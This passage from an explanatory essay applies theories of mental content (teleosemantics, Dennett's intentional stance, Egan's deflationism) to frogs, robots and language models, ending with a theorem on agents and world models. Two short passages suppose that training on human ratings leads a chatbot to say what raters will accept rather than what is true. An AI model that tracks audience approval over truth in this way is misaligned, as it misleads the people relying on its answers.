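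Fodor's test favours "small dark moving thing" as the content of the frog's state. If every fly turned white, flies would no longer set off the state, but pellets still would. If small dark moving things no longer set it off, flies wouldn't either. Fodor accepted that the frog therefore makes no mistake about pellets. But the same argument also seems to make the state about the frog's own retina. A dark object sets off the state only by casting a moving spot on the retina, and if the spot lost its effect, so would the object.

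Fodor replied that dogs can look so different from one another that no single pattern on the retina causes all our thoughts about them. This is plausible for dogs, but much less so for a detector that responds to one narrow kind of spot. Critics also ask why the dependence holds. In a person, it may hold because the person already means dogs by the state, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

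### Content from biological function

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if Z happens because X is there, and X is there because it does Z. The encyclopedia describes an awkward case for this definition, in which a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go. The current flows through him because he is gripping the pole, and he is still gripping it because the current flows, so by Wright's definition the function of his grip is to let electricity run through him.

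Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid this by requiring selection. On their view, an organ's function is roughly what earlier organs of its type did that led natural selection to favour them. An organ can therefore have a function it fails to perform, as when a diseased pineal gland can't secrete melatonin. Teleosemantics, the family of theories that base content on function, uses this to explain error. A state whose function is to indicate food is in error when it becomes active and there is no food. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts the treatment of error as one of the approach's advantages.

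Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog's state means. Millikan starts from the mechanisms that use the state to make the frog snap and swallow. These mechanisms helped the frog's ancestors only when the object was food, so the state means "food", and it is wrong when the frog snaps at a pellet. Neander starts from the visual mechanism that produces the state. Selection favoured this mechanism for responding to small dark moving things, which is how it helped frogs find food, so the state means "small dark moving thing". The frog can still be wrong on Neander's account, for instance if a damaged cell fires in response to a large pale leaf.

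Both accounts rely on the same evolutionary history, in which the ancestors that survived caught flies, ate food and responded to dark moving things in the same act. PhilPapers' *teleological accounts of mental content* gives this as the main objection to the whole approach, because the contents are indeterminate if the functions are.

Neander's version also has to explain why the state isn't about the spot on the retina. According to a paper by Lance Balthazar on PhilArchive, Peter Schulte has extended her theory by making perceptual constancy central to it. Balthazar argues that the way we see colours raises difficulties for this proposal.

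### Shea's account

On Shea's account, a system has a task if it reliably produces some outcome in varied circumstances and some process has stabilised its behaviour because of that outcome. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to keeping the system going. A state's content is the condition that, through relations the system exploits, explains how the system succeeds at the task.

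For the frog, the stabilised outcome is getting food. Snapping at a place tends to produce a meal when food is there, so the correlation between the state and food explains the frog's success. The state also tracks dark moving things, which in ponds are usually food, but explaining the success that way takes an extra step. Shea prefers the content that explains success most directly. This makes snapping at a pellet a case of misrepresentation, but it may not settle whether the content is "food", "edible insect" or something in between. If no part of the frog treats edible insects differently from other food, there may be no fact about which of these is right. Others, such as Frances Egan, think that content belongs to the researcher's explanation in any case.

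### Can training play the part of evolution?

Functions can come from processes other than evolution. The encyclopedia reports that David Papineau, like Dretske, bases some functions on learning, and that Justin Garson counts differential retention as selection. On Garson's view, a process can select connections between brain cells by keeping some and losing others, even if the connections don't reproduce.

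Gradient descent, the procedure that shifts a network's weights to reduce its error, fits Garson's idea better than Neander's definition. The network has no ancestors or competing copies, but some of its weights, like those of the stairs unit, are there because of what they contribute to performance. A state may also carry information about the weather simply because of the random weights the network started with, and if that state never affected the error, training gave it no function.

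The next difficulty is what training selects for. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose its training text reads "Mia put the keys in the drawer. Later she moved them. Now the keys are on the shelf." The text has already mentioned that the shelf is the only other place in the room where she keeps things. Before the last word, the model gives "shelf" a probability of 0.5 and "table" a probability of 0.2. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is

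L = −ln p(actual next token)

so here it is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the model had given "shelf" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11. The model calculates a score for each token before turning the scores into probabilities. The loss changes with the score of token k at the rate p(k) − y(k), where y(k) is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token. This gives −0.5 for "shelf" and +0.2 for "table", so training raises the first score and lowers the second. Nothing in the calculation refers to the keys.

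Suppose the model has an internal state that becomes active when the narrator of a passage says the keys are on the shelf. The state might be about the keys, what the text has described, or the next token. If the narrator is lying and the keys are in his pocket, a state about the keys is wrong. A state about the text is right, and so is one about the next token, because the next word is still "shelf". Training rewards the model equally for predicting "shelf" whether the narrator is lying or telling the truth.

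We can often rule out the next token as what the state represents, because the same state may help the model predict different words twenty words later, when Mia reaches up for the keys. Choosing between the text and the keys is harder, and the theories divide much as they did over the frog. On Neander's theory, the state represents what it responds to, and the nearest candidate is the wording of the text. On Millikan's, it represents what the later layers depend on, which is that the text continues in a certain way. Shea's account could favour the keys if honest writers' words follow the facts and the model predicts well across many different sentences because its state follows the same facts. But patterns in the writing could also explain this success without reference to the keys.

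### The vector grounding argument

The psychologist Stevan Harnad raised a similar problem in 1990 for programs that manipulate symbols. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can look up one string of characters and find others, but can't learn what any of them refers to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same problem for language models, which compute with vectors, or lists of numbers. It asks whether the vectors can be about dogs or rainstorms, or whether they get all their meaning from the people who read the output.

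They argue that the vectors can be about such things. They separate five senses of "grounding", including links between words, links between words and sensations, and the shared understanding that speakers build up in a conversation. They take the relevant sense to be referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it refers to. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) accepts this choice but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

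Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to show why sensations aren't enough to make a state about the world. A device records everything people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network learns to continue these recordings. The network would connect the word "football" with the look of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But, like a language model, it would only be predicting the next piece of a record that people had produced. So if the language model's states need something more to be about footballs, this network's states do too.

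The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions. A system's internal states must have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

For the first condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the things people write about influence what they write. The model's connection to uranium is indirect, through these writers, but most people's connection is indirect too. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, yet we can think about it because others have told us about it.

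Their main argument for the second condition concerns the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. In a common method, people rank the model's answers by standards that include factual accuracy, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to favor answers that the second model predicts would rank highly. States that help the chatbot give true answers persist because they carry information about the facts. If such a state later contributes to a false answer, it has failed at its function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents. The model doesn't have to be reliable, since a state can have a function and often fail to perform it.

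The argument that training makes a model's states track the world is weaker when people decide the reward, because they reward answers they believe to be true. If the raters share a popular misconception, a model that repeats it gets full reward. A frog that swallows a pellet, by contrast, gets no nourishment, which is a reason to say that selection favoured its response because it caught food, not because it caught dark objects. The states that persist through training may therefore have the function of tracking what raters will accept. The argument is stronger where something other than opinion decides the reward, as when a computer runs the program the model has written and checks the result.

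One might also object that if the states' function depends on people's judgements, their meaning is only borrowed. According to the encyclopedia, a theory of the most basic kind of content can't rely on functions that depend on somebody's thoughts. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they don't claim that the model's content is basic in this sense. They distinguish how a state came to have content from whether it has any now. Similarly, a pupil's beliefs are her own even if she acquired them through a teacher's corrections.

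More tentatively, they argue that predicting text may sometimes be enough without this further training. Because one state of affairs can be described in many ways, a network can often predict more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Their best example is a network trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose internal states encode the position on the board and affect which moves it predicts. This is good evidence that prediction can favour states that track a position. It is less useful for separating the world from the text, because the list of moves determines the position and so cannot misdescribe it the way a lying narrator can misdescribe events.

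On their view, sensors and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to be about the world. SayCan, a robot system, uses a language model to break an instruction into steps that a separate controller carries out. The model doesn't learn from the robot's successes and failures, so the body adds nothing to what its states are about. A model such as RT-2 does learn to turn pictures and instructions into movements that achieve a goal. This training could give its states functions connected with the objects the robot handles.

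*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what we gain by showing that a model's states refer to things if this isn't evidence that the model understands them. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that the states can refer to things, not that the model understands them. Cells in the visual cortex, similarly, may represent edges without understanding them. Reference without understanding would still matter, because a false answer would then misrepresent the world rather than just being an unlikely string of words.

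### Content, error and use in AI

Poth and Schuster claim that representation in AI differs from biological representation in content, error and use. Each difference is a reason to be cautious about applying a theory developed for animals, such as frogs, to a language model.

A network may divide up the world in ways that have no human equivalent. In a post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that what a model represents is partly or wholly alien to us, because its training and what counts as success for it are so unlike ours. A researcher who labels a state "dog" might then be using the nearest human word for something that matters for prediction but that we have no word for.

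The frog that eats pellets goes hungry, whereas a false answer may never affect a chatbot in use. Wu (2026) argues in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that, for the kind of representation Wu is interested in, the system's own organisation must treat a mismatch as a failure. It isn't enough that an observer can see the mismatch. During training, the loss registers some mistakes, but the training program calculates it, and it usually plays no part once the weights are fixed. Wu also argues that theories such as teleosemantics explain which content a representation has but assume a system already organised to represent, and doubts that language models have clearly become such systems.

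A frog's internal state guides the frog's own tongue, while a language model's state contributes to words that someone else may act on. The boundaries of the language model's system are also less clear. If a program combines a language model with a search tool and a stored memory, the content might belong to the model's activations or to the state of the whole program. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise this question, and suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories.

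These differences make it unsafe to infer from an animal case that a similar-looking state in a network has the same kind of content, but they don't show that language models have no content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that neural networks may need their own theory, but they expect it to serve the same purposes, including explaining error and predicting what happens when researchers intervene on a state.

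### Identical networks with different histories

If a brain state's content depends on its history, an exact duplicate of that state can lack the content. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a man. This Swampman walks to the man's house and greets the man's friends. Neither evolution nor learning gave Swampman's brain states any functions, so classical versions of teleosemantics imply that he has no thoughts about the house or the friends, which many people find hard to believe.

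Defenders can reply that an intuition about a freak accident is weak evidence against a theory of what content really is, just as our ability to recognise water doesn't make us experts on its chemistry. Shea takes a milder position, according to Landau and Keren. He accepts that Swampman has no settled contents at first, but thinks Swampman can acquire them by interacting with his surroundings and learning from feedback.

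Networks are easier to duplicate than people because a network's weights are a list of numbers. If an engineer copies a network's file because the network works well, the copy plausibly inherits the original's functions. If a random number generator happened to produce the same list, the result would be a Swampman. If its weights never changed again, it couldn't acquire content by further learning. But if people kept using it because it worked, its states could still acquire functions under Garson's idea of selection by retention.

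A third case involves no lucky accident. Suppose one company trains a network on records of a board game, and another trains a network on the log of a chemical plant whose valves happen to open and close by the same rules and are recorded in the same symbols. If the two networks start with the same random weights and are trained on identical strings in the same order, the calculations will be the same and so will the final weights. Yet on a theory that bases content on training history, a state in the first network may be about a piece on a square, and the same state in the second about an open valve. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of teleological theories tend to accept this sort of result for people, allowing that two physical replicas can think about different things.

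Every probe and intervention would give the same result on both networks. They would also produce the same output from the same input, so the difference in content can't help us predict what either will do. It can help explain why the first network's outputs suit the game and the second's suit the plant, and it determines what would make each of them wrong. A researcher can study either network to find out whether it keeps track of something with this structure, but she has to know where the training data came from to tell whether that thing is a game or a chemical plant.

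## Is content a fact about the system or a useful way of describing it?

If two networks have the same weights and outputs, but one is supposed to be about a board game and the other about a chemical plant, the content may not be in either network. Perhaps we say that networks represent things only because this is a useful way to describe them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett started from the usefulness of such descriptions but denied that this made them arbitrary.

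### Three ways to predict a chess program

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move when you are playing against it. From the physical stance, you use the laws of physics to trace what happens in every component. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, you assume the computer works as its makers intended and follow the instructions in its program. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational opponent and ask what it ought to do.

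In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) explains how to predict a system's behavior using the intentional stance. Someone taking this stance treats the system as a rational agent and works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. They then predict that it will act to satisfy those desires in the light of those beliefs.

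Suppose you leave a knight where a chess computer can take it, but taking it would lose the computer a rook three moves later. The computer has information about the whole board, so you assume it believes that taking the knight would lose the rook. You also assume that it wants to win, and so doesn't want to give up a rook for a knight. You therefore predict that it will leave the knight alone, without knowing anything about its circuits or program. The stance often can't single out one move, but it can narrow the many legal moves down to perhaps half a dozen reasonable ones.

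Dennett's rule is to attribute to a system beliefs in all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Attributing a false belief requires a special explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. For example, if someone covers a robot vacuum cleaner's camera and carries it from the living room into the hall, the robot ought to believe that it is still in the living room. The intentional stance therefore allows for error without reference to the numbers in the robot's memory.

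### All there is to having beliefs

In 1971, Dennett set aside whether a chess computer really has beliefs, since we would predict the same moves whether we spoke of its beliefs or its stored information. Ten years later, he made the stronger claim that all there is to being a believer is being a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict from the intentional stance. On this view, such a system believes something if that belief appears in the interpretation that best predicts what it does.

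One worry is that this would mean that everything has beliefs. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that the stance gives us no new power to predict here, because we already knew what the lectern would do and invented a belief and a desire to match.

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. Martians who knew enough physics could predict everything people do by calculating the motions of particles, and they would find us as simple as engineers find thermostats. This seems to imply that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who are not clever enough to predict our behavior without the stance.

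Dennett answers that Martians who predicted human behavior from physics alone would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market, and they would not see what all these ways have in common from a description of particles. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, which predicts behavior by attributing beliefs and desires, but how well it works is a matter of fact.

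Ramsey looks for inner states that function as representations. Dennett instead starts with a system whose behaviour we can predict by taking the intentional stance, and then interprets some of its inner states as representations because of their role in regulating that behaviour.

Daniel Dennett sees no sharp line between a thermostat and a person. A simple thermostat has so few connections to the world that the same device could control the water level in a tank. Suppose we add a camera that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other uses the device could have. Eventually we can't think of anywhere else it would work, and we say that it has beliefs about heat and about the room it heats.

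### Real patterns

Many philosophers took Dennett to be saying that beliefs are useful fictions. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a 1987 passage where he sketched what he saw as an emerging consensus that there are strictly speaking no beliefs or desires, but that in practice we can't do without talk of them. Dennett himself compared beliefs to centres of gravity. You can't find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but you can use it to predict whether the chair will tip over.

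Dennett gives his main answer to the charge in *Real Patterns* (1991). He describes pictures made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produces five black bars. A program then adds noise by changing some dots at random. Dennett asks how much noise there can be before the bars are no longer really there.

Dennett's test is whether the bars help us to describe the picture more briefly. To send someone an exact copy dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. Alternatively, we could send a short description of the bars and a record of the exceptions. If the program flips each dot with probability p, the record needs on average about

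900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)] bits

with the best possible code. At 1% noise, about nine dots are wrong and the exceptions cost about 73 bits. At 25% noise, about 225 dots are wrong and the exceptions cost about 730 bits. This still saves 170 bits, less the few we need to describe the bars. At 50% noise, the exceptions cost 900 bits and we save nothing.

For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a full list of the data, whether or not anyone has found that description. In his example of an image of bars made of dots, the bars are therefore real even at 25% noise, when a quarter of the dots don't fit them. Beliefs can be real in the same way, even though people are sometimes forgetful or irrational and act in ways we wouldn't expect from their beliefs and desires.

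Predicting what a system will do can take far less calculation if we treat it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett's example is the Game of Life, a grid of squares that are each on or off. At every step, a square with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a square with exactly three turns on or stays on, and all others turn off or stay off. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these squares. We could then predict its next move by calculating trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps, or we could ask what a good player would do.

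Dennett treats a high-level model, such as a description of someone's beliefs, as a compressed record of detailed behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that how data scientists work in practice complicates this idea and undermines the usual reason for calling the patterns these models describe real.

Dennett also has a less technical test, which is whether someone could make money by betting on the pattern. Someone who considers people's beliefs and desires when betting on what they will do should do much better than chance. Dennett remarks that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers claim to see in human affairs, but never by betting on them.

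### Two observers who are both right

Dennett imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate for longer. If each bet wins or loses one pound, and Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, Jones makes 50p per bet on average and Brown makes 90p. Jones still earns more than Brown if he can bet twice as often. Both patterns are real, and which one to use depends on how much time each man has and how many mistakes he can tolerate.

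In this case, Brown's pattern is more accurate. Dennett then describes a case in which neither observer has the more accurate pattern. Jones and Brown attribute slightly different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Suppose they each make 100 predictions about what she will do. They agree on 80 and are right about 72 of those. They disagree on the other 20, and each is right about ten, with no pattern that would let either man improve his theory. Each has therefore made 82 correct predictions. Someone who knew both interpretations could do better by betting only when they agree, but this wouldn't show which man was right about Ella when they differ.

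Dennett thinks that when two men interpret Ella's behaviour differently, there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives her real beliefs. Each man treats his own interpretation's failures as noise, and neither is cheating. But an interpretation is wrong if it can explain Ella's behaviour only through one far-fetched story after another. In *True Believers*, Dennett also says that radically different interpretations that work equally well are a negligible problem in practice for systems as complex as human beings.

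Rival interpretations may be a particular problem for chatbots. Suppose one researcher says that a chatbot tries to tell the truth, and another says that it tries to say what people will accept. Both predict most of its answers, because people usually accept the truth. Each also correctly predicts half of the remaining answers, but neither can find a rule for which ones. On Dennett's view, we may then have no reason beyond convenience to choose between saying that the chatbot's states are about the facts and saying that they are about its audience.

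### What realists expect to find inside

Realists about content think that particular states inside the system have content whether or not anyone interprets them. On this view, content helps to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails, as a map's accuracy helps to explain whether a driver arrives.

Fodor held a very strong version of this view, which Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism". As Dennett describes it, beliefs are real only if the pattern we see dimly in people's behaviour also exists, more clearly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. The dots would fit this view well, since the program that made them first drew perfect bars and then added the noise.

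But Dennett shows that a very different process can produce much the same picture. He scattered black dots around five vertical lines to form blurred bands with no edges. A second program then repeatedly chose three dots in a column and gave all three the colour of the majority, until fairly sharp bars appeared. He suggests that our beliefs may similarly look more definite than anything in our brains because we express them in separate words.

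This is a good reason not to infer a particular inner structure from behaviour, but it doesn't show that the inner structure is unimportant. Of the two robots in the corridor with six doors, one subtracts door numbers and the other looks up each move in a list. From the intentional stance, both know where the doors are, and we correctly predict that both will complete all 30 trips. A realist who has looked inside can also predict what will happen if something goes wrong. Changing the number the first robot stores for the second door makes all ten trips to or from that door fail, while changing one move in the second robot's list makes only one trip fail.

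The realist expected one small change to produce ten related errors in the first robot and a single error in the other, because the first robot uses a single state to stand for the second door on every trip. Dennett could sensibly describe the first robot as now having a false belief about that door, but the intentional stance alone gave us no reason to expect the difference in errors.

Dennett accepts that beliefs have effects. In his example, a "Free Lunch" sign in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict the size of the crowd better from what passers-by understand than from the colour of the sign. He argues that anyone who finds a predictive pattern like this has found a causal power. Realists can agree, but they also want to know which states inside the passers-by have this power.

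In *True Believers*, Dennett distinguishes the claim that there is a pattern in people's behaviour, which he thinks is beyond doubt, from the claim that a matching pattern in their brains produces it. He regards the second claim as an open scientific question, but thinks some version of it is probably true. This is because a small increase in what a system has to deal with can greatly increase its complexity, as when a seventh door adds 12 entries to the robot's list. The brain copes with new situations all the time, so it must have some more efficient way of representing them. But this argument is about how brains produce the behaviour, which for Dennett isn't what makes the behaviour a sign of real beliefs.

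### Egan's middle position

The philosopher Frances Egan is a realist about the vehicles of representation, but not about their content. Mace and Roskies's *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* summarises the view from her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. A theory of how the brain computes first identifies certain physical structures as vehicles, then specifies which mathematical function the brain computes with them. Egan holds that both the vehicles and the computation are real. When scientists add that a vehicle represents a face or an edge, they supply what she calls an intentional gloss, which relates the computation to what they wanted to explain.

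Scientists choose the gloss for their own purposes. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives the example of a brain area that responds to faces. Its activity also correlates with face-like shapes, and with two dots above a curved line. On Egan's view, a scientist says that the area represents faces because she and her readers are interested in how people recognise faces, not because anything in the brain makes this description more correct than the others.

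Suppose an engineer puts the subtracting robot's program into the controls of a lift. The program subtracts in the same way, but we now say its numbers represent floors. For Egan, this change of content is only a change in our gloss on the computation.

Egan counts facts about which inner states reliably go with which outside conditions as part of the scientific theory. The fact that larger numbers go with doors further to the right can therefore be used to explain why the robot reaches the correct door. She thinks that these facts, together with the computation, are enough to explain both success and failure. In her view, saying that the numbers represent doors adds no further explanation, although scientists can't in practice do without such descriptions.

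This view has the advantage of letting scientists use the word "represents" without first solving the frog problem. But it depends on identifying the vehicles without relying on their content, and Mace and Roskies doubt that this is possible. Neuroscientists record many signals at once. To find a vehicle, they look for activity that goes with something they already have in mind, such as the moment a light comes on. They then revise their ideas about the activity and its content together. For example, they may start by thinking that one cell's firing rate represents the light, and end by thinking that the pattern across a population of cells does.

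Mace and Roskies argue that if scientists need content to decide what counts as a vehicle, Egan can't treat the vehicle as real and the content as a mere convenience. They expect her view to collapse into either pragmatism about both or full realism.

Egan could reply that we may need a description to find something that doesn't depend on it. An archaeologist may use an old legend to find a buried wall, and the wall is there even if the legend is false. Mace and Roskies concede that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms, but they think it would be wrong to ignore the role content played in building the theory.

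The objection is stronger if different contents would lead scientists to group the same activity into different vehicles. Suppose a layer in the vacuum cleaner's network has a thousand units. One researcher finds a weighted sum of their activations that tracks the distance to the window, and another finds a different sum that tracks the brightness of the room. Either sum could be a vehicle. Egan could answer that the real vehicles are the sums that later layers respond to. Researchers can check this more easily in a neural network, where they know every weight, than in a brain. But a layer usually responds to many sums, and researchers may still have to ask what the sums represent in order to choose the interesting ones.

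### A defence based on face cells

Heemskerk accepts Egan's standards for what belongs in a scientific theory, but argues that content sometimes meets them. Egan requires that scientists use content to tell inner states apart, in such a way that a change in content would change the system itself. She also requires that a natural relation between the state and the world, rather than the scientist's need to communicate, determine the content.

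Heemskerk's main case is a 2017 study by Le Chang and Doris Tsao of cells in macaques' brains that respond to faces. They described each face by 50 numbers. Half of these concerned its shape, such as its width and the height of its eyes, and half concerned its appearance, such as the texture of the skin. They found that a cell's response depended on how well the face matched a direction in this 50-dimensional space. If f is the list of numbers for the face and a is the list of weights for the cell, the cell computes the dot product:

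f · a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + f₅₀a₅₀

In a smaller example, a face has the values (2, 1, 3, 0), where the first two numbers describe shape and the last two describe appearance. A cell with weights (1, 2, 0, 0) gives 2 + 2 = 4, which depends only on shape. A cell with weights (0, 0, 1, 2) gives 3 + 0 = 3, which depends only on appearance. Both cells compute a dot product. Chang and Tsao distinguished the two kinds of cell by what they responded to, and Heemskerk concludes that this distinction relied on content, not the mathematical function.

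Egan could reply that the two cells have different weights and so compute slightly different functions. Heemskerk answers that nothing in the mathematics explains why the weights have these values. We can explain them only by saying which features of faces the cells respond to. But Egan already allows the theory to include facts about what an inner state reliably correlates with, so Heemskerk also has to show that content is more than reliable correlation.

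Heemskerk answers that many things correlate with a cell's activity, but the rest of the brain can use only some of them. Suppose that a cell fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, and that the cells it sends signals to treat every rate above 50 as 50. A scientist could use the cell's firing rate to tell which colour the animal sees, but the rest of the brain could not. Heemskerk would therefore not count the difference between blue and green as part of what this cell represents to the animal. A state can represent only what the system can pick up from the world and its later stages can decode, regardless of the scientist's interests.

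This is a good answer to the charge that scientists can choose any content they like, but it works less well against the case of the lift. The robot decodes its numbers in the same way whether they correspond to doors or floors, so the content can change without the system changing. Heemskerk imagines that all faces become flat but give off distinctive sounds, and argues that the face cells would then either fail or have to work differently. But if the sounds produced exactly the same 50 numbers, the cells would work as they did before.

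Heemskerk says that the cells represent shape in the technical sense that Chang and Tsao define, and that calling them representations of faces is only a gloss. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers can reconstruct a face from the activity of about 200 cells, but the hypothesis that the monkey's brain decodes this activity in a similar way still needs testing.

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond thinks that talk of representation may be useful because it lets scientists apply the structure of one thing to another. Engineers call the voltages in a circuit 1s and 0s, which helps them design and understand the circuit in terms of logic. Similarly, researchers describe the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical events, in terms of the movements of the sun and moon. They can test whether this description fits the gears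 without deciding whether the gears really represent the moon. Richmond is questioning an assumption behind much of this debate. Philosophers usually suppose that if it is useful to say a brain area represents something, the reason must be that the area has a special property, representation, which they then try to define.

So he doesn't think every attribution of content is acceptable, but he leaves aside whether the system really represents anything, as he does in his reply to Favela and Machery.

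### Why coherence comes free with one view and not the other

The choice between the stance and realism also affects how well a system's beliefs and goals must fit together. Shea makes this point in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, an April 2026 post about what it takes for an AI system to be an agent. If we attribute goals by looking for a pattern in behaviour, we can attribute them only to a system whose behaviour has some coherence. But if goals are real inner states, each with its own content, a system could have several that conflict.

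Shea's example is a person at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants friends to think well of them. To act sensibly, the person has to weigh these goals against each other in a fairly stable way, rather than eating greedily one moment and trying to undo the impression the next.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner has one state that sends it to the dock when its battery is low, and another that sends it towards crumbs. Halfway to the dock it detects some crumbs and turns back, then turns towards the dock again, and keeps alternating until the battery is flat. From the intentional stance, it is hard to say what the robot wants, because no sensible combination of beliefs and desires would predict this behaviour. A realist can say that the robot has two genuine representations of goals and no means of choosing between them.

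Shea concludes from this that realists who want to explain agency must also require a system to have ways of keeping its representations consistent and its actions from defeating one another. More sophisticated systems need these more, because having more elaborate ways of pursuing goals gives them more ways of undermining those goals. He doesn't use the point to argue for or against realism.

The same seems to be true of models of the world. The robot vacuum might use one stored position to find the dock and another to avoid the stairs, and the two positions might differ. A realist could find that both states represent the robot's position and still doubt that the robot has a single model of the room. To show that it does, a researcher would need to find that the robot uses each state to correct the other, or that it uses the same state for both tasks.

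### "Only behaves as if it has a world model"

For a realist, a system that has a world model really differs from one that only behaves as if it has one. Two systems may behave alike in every situation anyone has tried, even though only one uses an internal structure that represents its surroundings. On this view, the statement that a network only behaves as if it has a world model is a claim about the network's internal structure, and it could be false even if every prediction about the network's behaviour has been correct.

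For Dennett, the phrase "only as if" marks a much smaller difference. He thinks we would never finish trying to separate the systems that really have beliefs from those we merely find it useful to treat that way. On his view, if we can reliably predict what a network will do across a wide range of new situations by supposing that it knows how its surroundings are arranged, it needs nothing more to have that knowledge. We could still say "only as if" when the predictions fail outside a narrow range or when, as with the lectern, we learn nothing new from them, but we would then be criticizing the quality of the pattern rather than whatever produces it.

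On Egan's view, it is a matter of fact whether the network contains a structure that it computes with and that reliably changes with the network's surroundings. But whether we should call this structure a model of a board game or of a chemical plant depends on which of them we are trying to explain.

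## Can competent behaviour alone show that a system has a world model?

If a robot vacuum cleaner reaches its dock from any room, by routes it has never taken before, we naturally conclude that it has some kind of map. A theorem supports this kind of inference for some classes of system. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that if an agent is good at reaching a wide enough range of goals, an outsider can compute an accurate model of its environment from its choices.

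### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always has at least two actions to choose from. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state, and these probabilities never change. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It always knows which state it is in, and it never chooses at random.

Someone gives the agent a goal, such as "go to the kitchen, then clean it, then return to the dock". A goal can also contain several alternative sequences of steps, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

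The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth n, meaning that its probability of success at each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any agent could achieve. A perfect agent has a δ of 0, and an agent with a δ of 0.2 has at least 80% of the best possible chance.

Let P be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem states that an outsider who knows only how the agent responds to goals can calculate an estimate P̂ such that

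|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The possible error gets smaller as the agent masters deeper goals, and larger as it falls further short of perfection.

### How choices reveal a probability

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner gets over the raised sill between the living room and the hall on 30% of its attempts. We don't know this figure, and the robot can't report it, so we give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It first turns left or right, then drives at the sill ten times, returning to where it started after each attempt. If it turned left, it achieves the goal by getting over at most r times. If it turned right, it has to get over more than r times.

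Since the robot must make all ten attempts either way, it can't influence how many succeed. Its only decision is the first turn, and a perfect robot turns towards the likelier result. When r is 2, the probability of at most 2 successes is 0.38 and that of more than 2 is 0.62, so it turns right. When r is 3, the probability of at most 3 successes is 0.65, so it turns left. We raise r one step at a time, see that the robot switches at 3, and divide 3 by the ten attempts to get 0.3.

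Getting exactly the right answer is partly luck, because a perfect robot would switch at 3 for any true probability between about 0.26 and 0.35. The ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145. With a thousand attempts, the maximum error falls to about 0.014. A less competent robot gives a less precise answer. If δ is 0.5, the robot could switch at 2, 3 or 4 and still meet the theorem's standard.

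By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, we recover a full model of how the environment works. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals that involved up to 50 repetitions, the recovered probabilities were off by an average of 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps, and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. However, the researchers built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model but doesn't show that agents built without one will acquire it.

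### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

The result doesn't hold for an agent whose goals all have to be achieved by its next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be perfect without its choices ruling out any value from 0 to 1 for any transition probability.

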